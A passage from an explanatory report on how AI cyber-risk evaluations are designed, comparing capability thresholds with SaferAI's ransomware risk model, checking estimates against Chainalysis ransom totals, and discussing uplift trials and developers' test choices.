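Partly for this reason, some evaluators prefer to base decisions on what a model can do. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has reached one. They recommend that evaluators debate the threshold while designing the test, before anyone has seen the result. For an attack by a company's own software developer, the threshold might be whether the AI can write code that spreads through the company's network undetected by standard security products.

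This makes the final decision clearer, but choosing a threshold depends on the same unknowns as a risk model. The two approaches are compatible. Gekker and colleagues derive their thresholds from specific attack scenarios, much as SaferAI does, and Omer Nevo, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the SaferAI study.

### Checks against real attacks

SaferAI has compared part of its ransomware model with real ransom payments. Its estimates imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million in ransoms a year. If everyone in the ransomware business earned at the same rate, the annual total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the real total for 2024 at $813 million.

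The figures are reasonably close, but the comparison is a weak test. The real total includes ransoms from large companies, and SaferAI had already used Chainalysis data to estimate how often victims pay. The comparison also covers only the world without AI, so it provides no evidence about the link between benchmark scores and harm.

Researchers could test that link by publishing a forecast for AI models at a certain level and later comparing it with recorded attacks. Ransomware is common enough for this comparison, but a forecast range of $30 million to $2.9 billion would fit almost any outcome. Forecasts of narrower quantities, such as the share of break-ins that end with encrypted files, would be easier to prove wrong.

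Experiments could replace some of the guesses sooner. Like SecureBio, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using uplift trials to learn how to predict uplift from benchmark scores. It also suggests that, at a minimum, results on one harmless task in such a trial should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks that the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. The trials could improve estimates of an attacker's chance of success, but researchers would still have to estimate the number of attackers another way.

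### Whether developers use risk models to choose tests

SaferAI hopes evaluators will use its risk models to find where a new benchmark would most reduce uncertainty. Ransom negotiation is an obvious candidate, since the experts disagreed about it and had only hacking benchmarks to go by.

Among the developers' methods described so far, Google DeepMind's comes closest to estimating harm. It matches cyber challenges to the expensive stages of past attacks, and SaferAI started its own scenarios from Google DeepMind's list of attack types. But Google DeepMind's calculation covers only what an attack costs the attacker, not how many attacks there will be or how much damage they will do.

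Murray and colleagues say that AI developers usually compare a model's abilities with a threshold, without measuring the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers and researchers have made only limited use of established risk-analysis methods for the most advanced AI. Both accounts suggest that calculations of expected harm still have little influence on which tests developers run.
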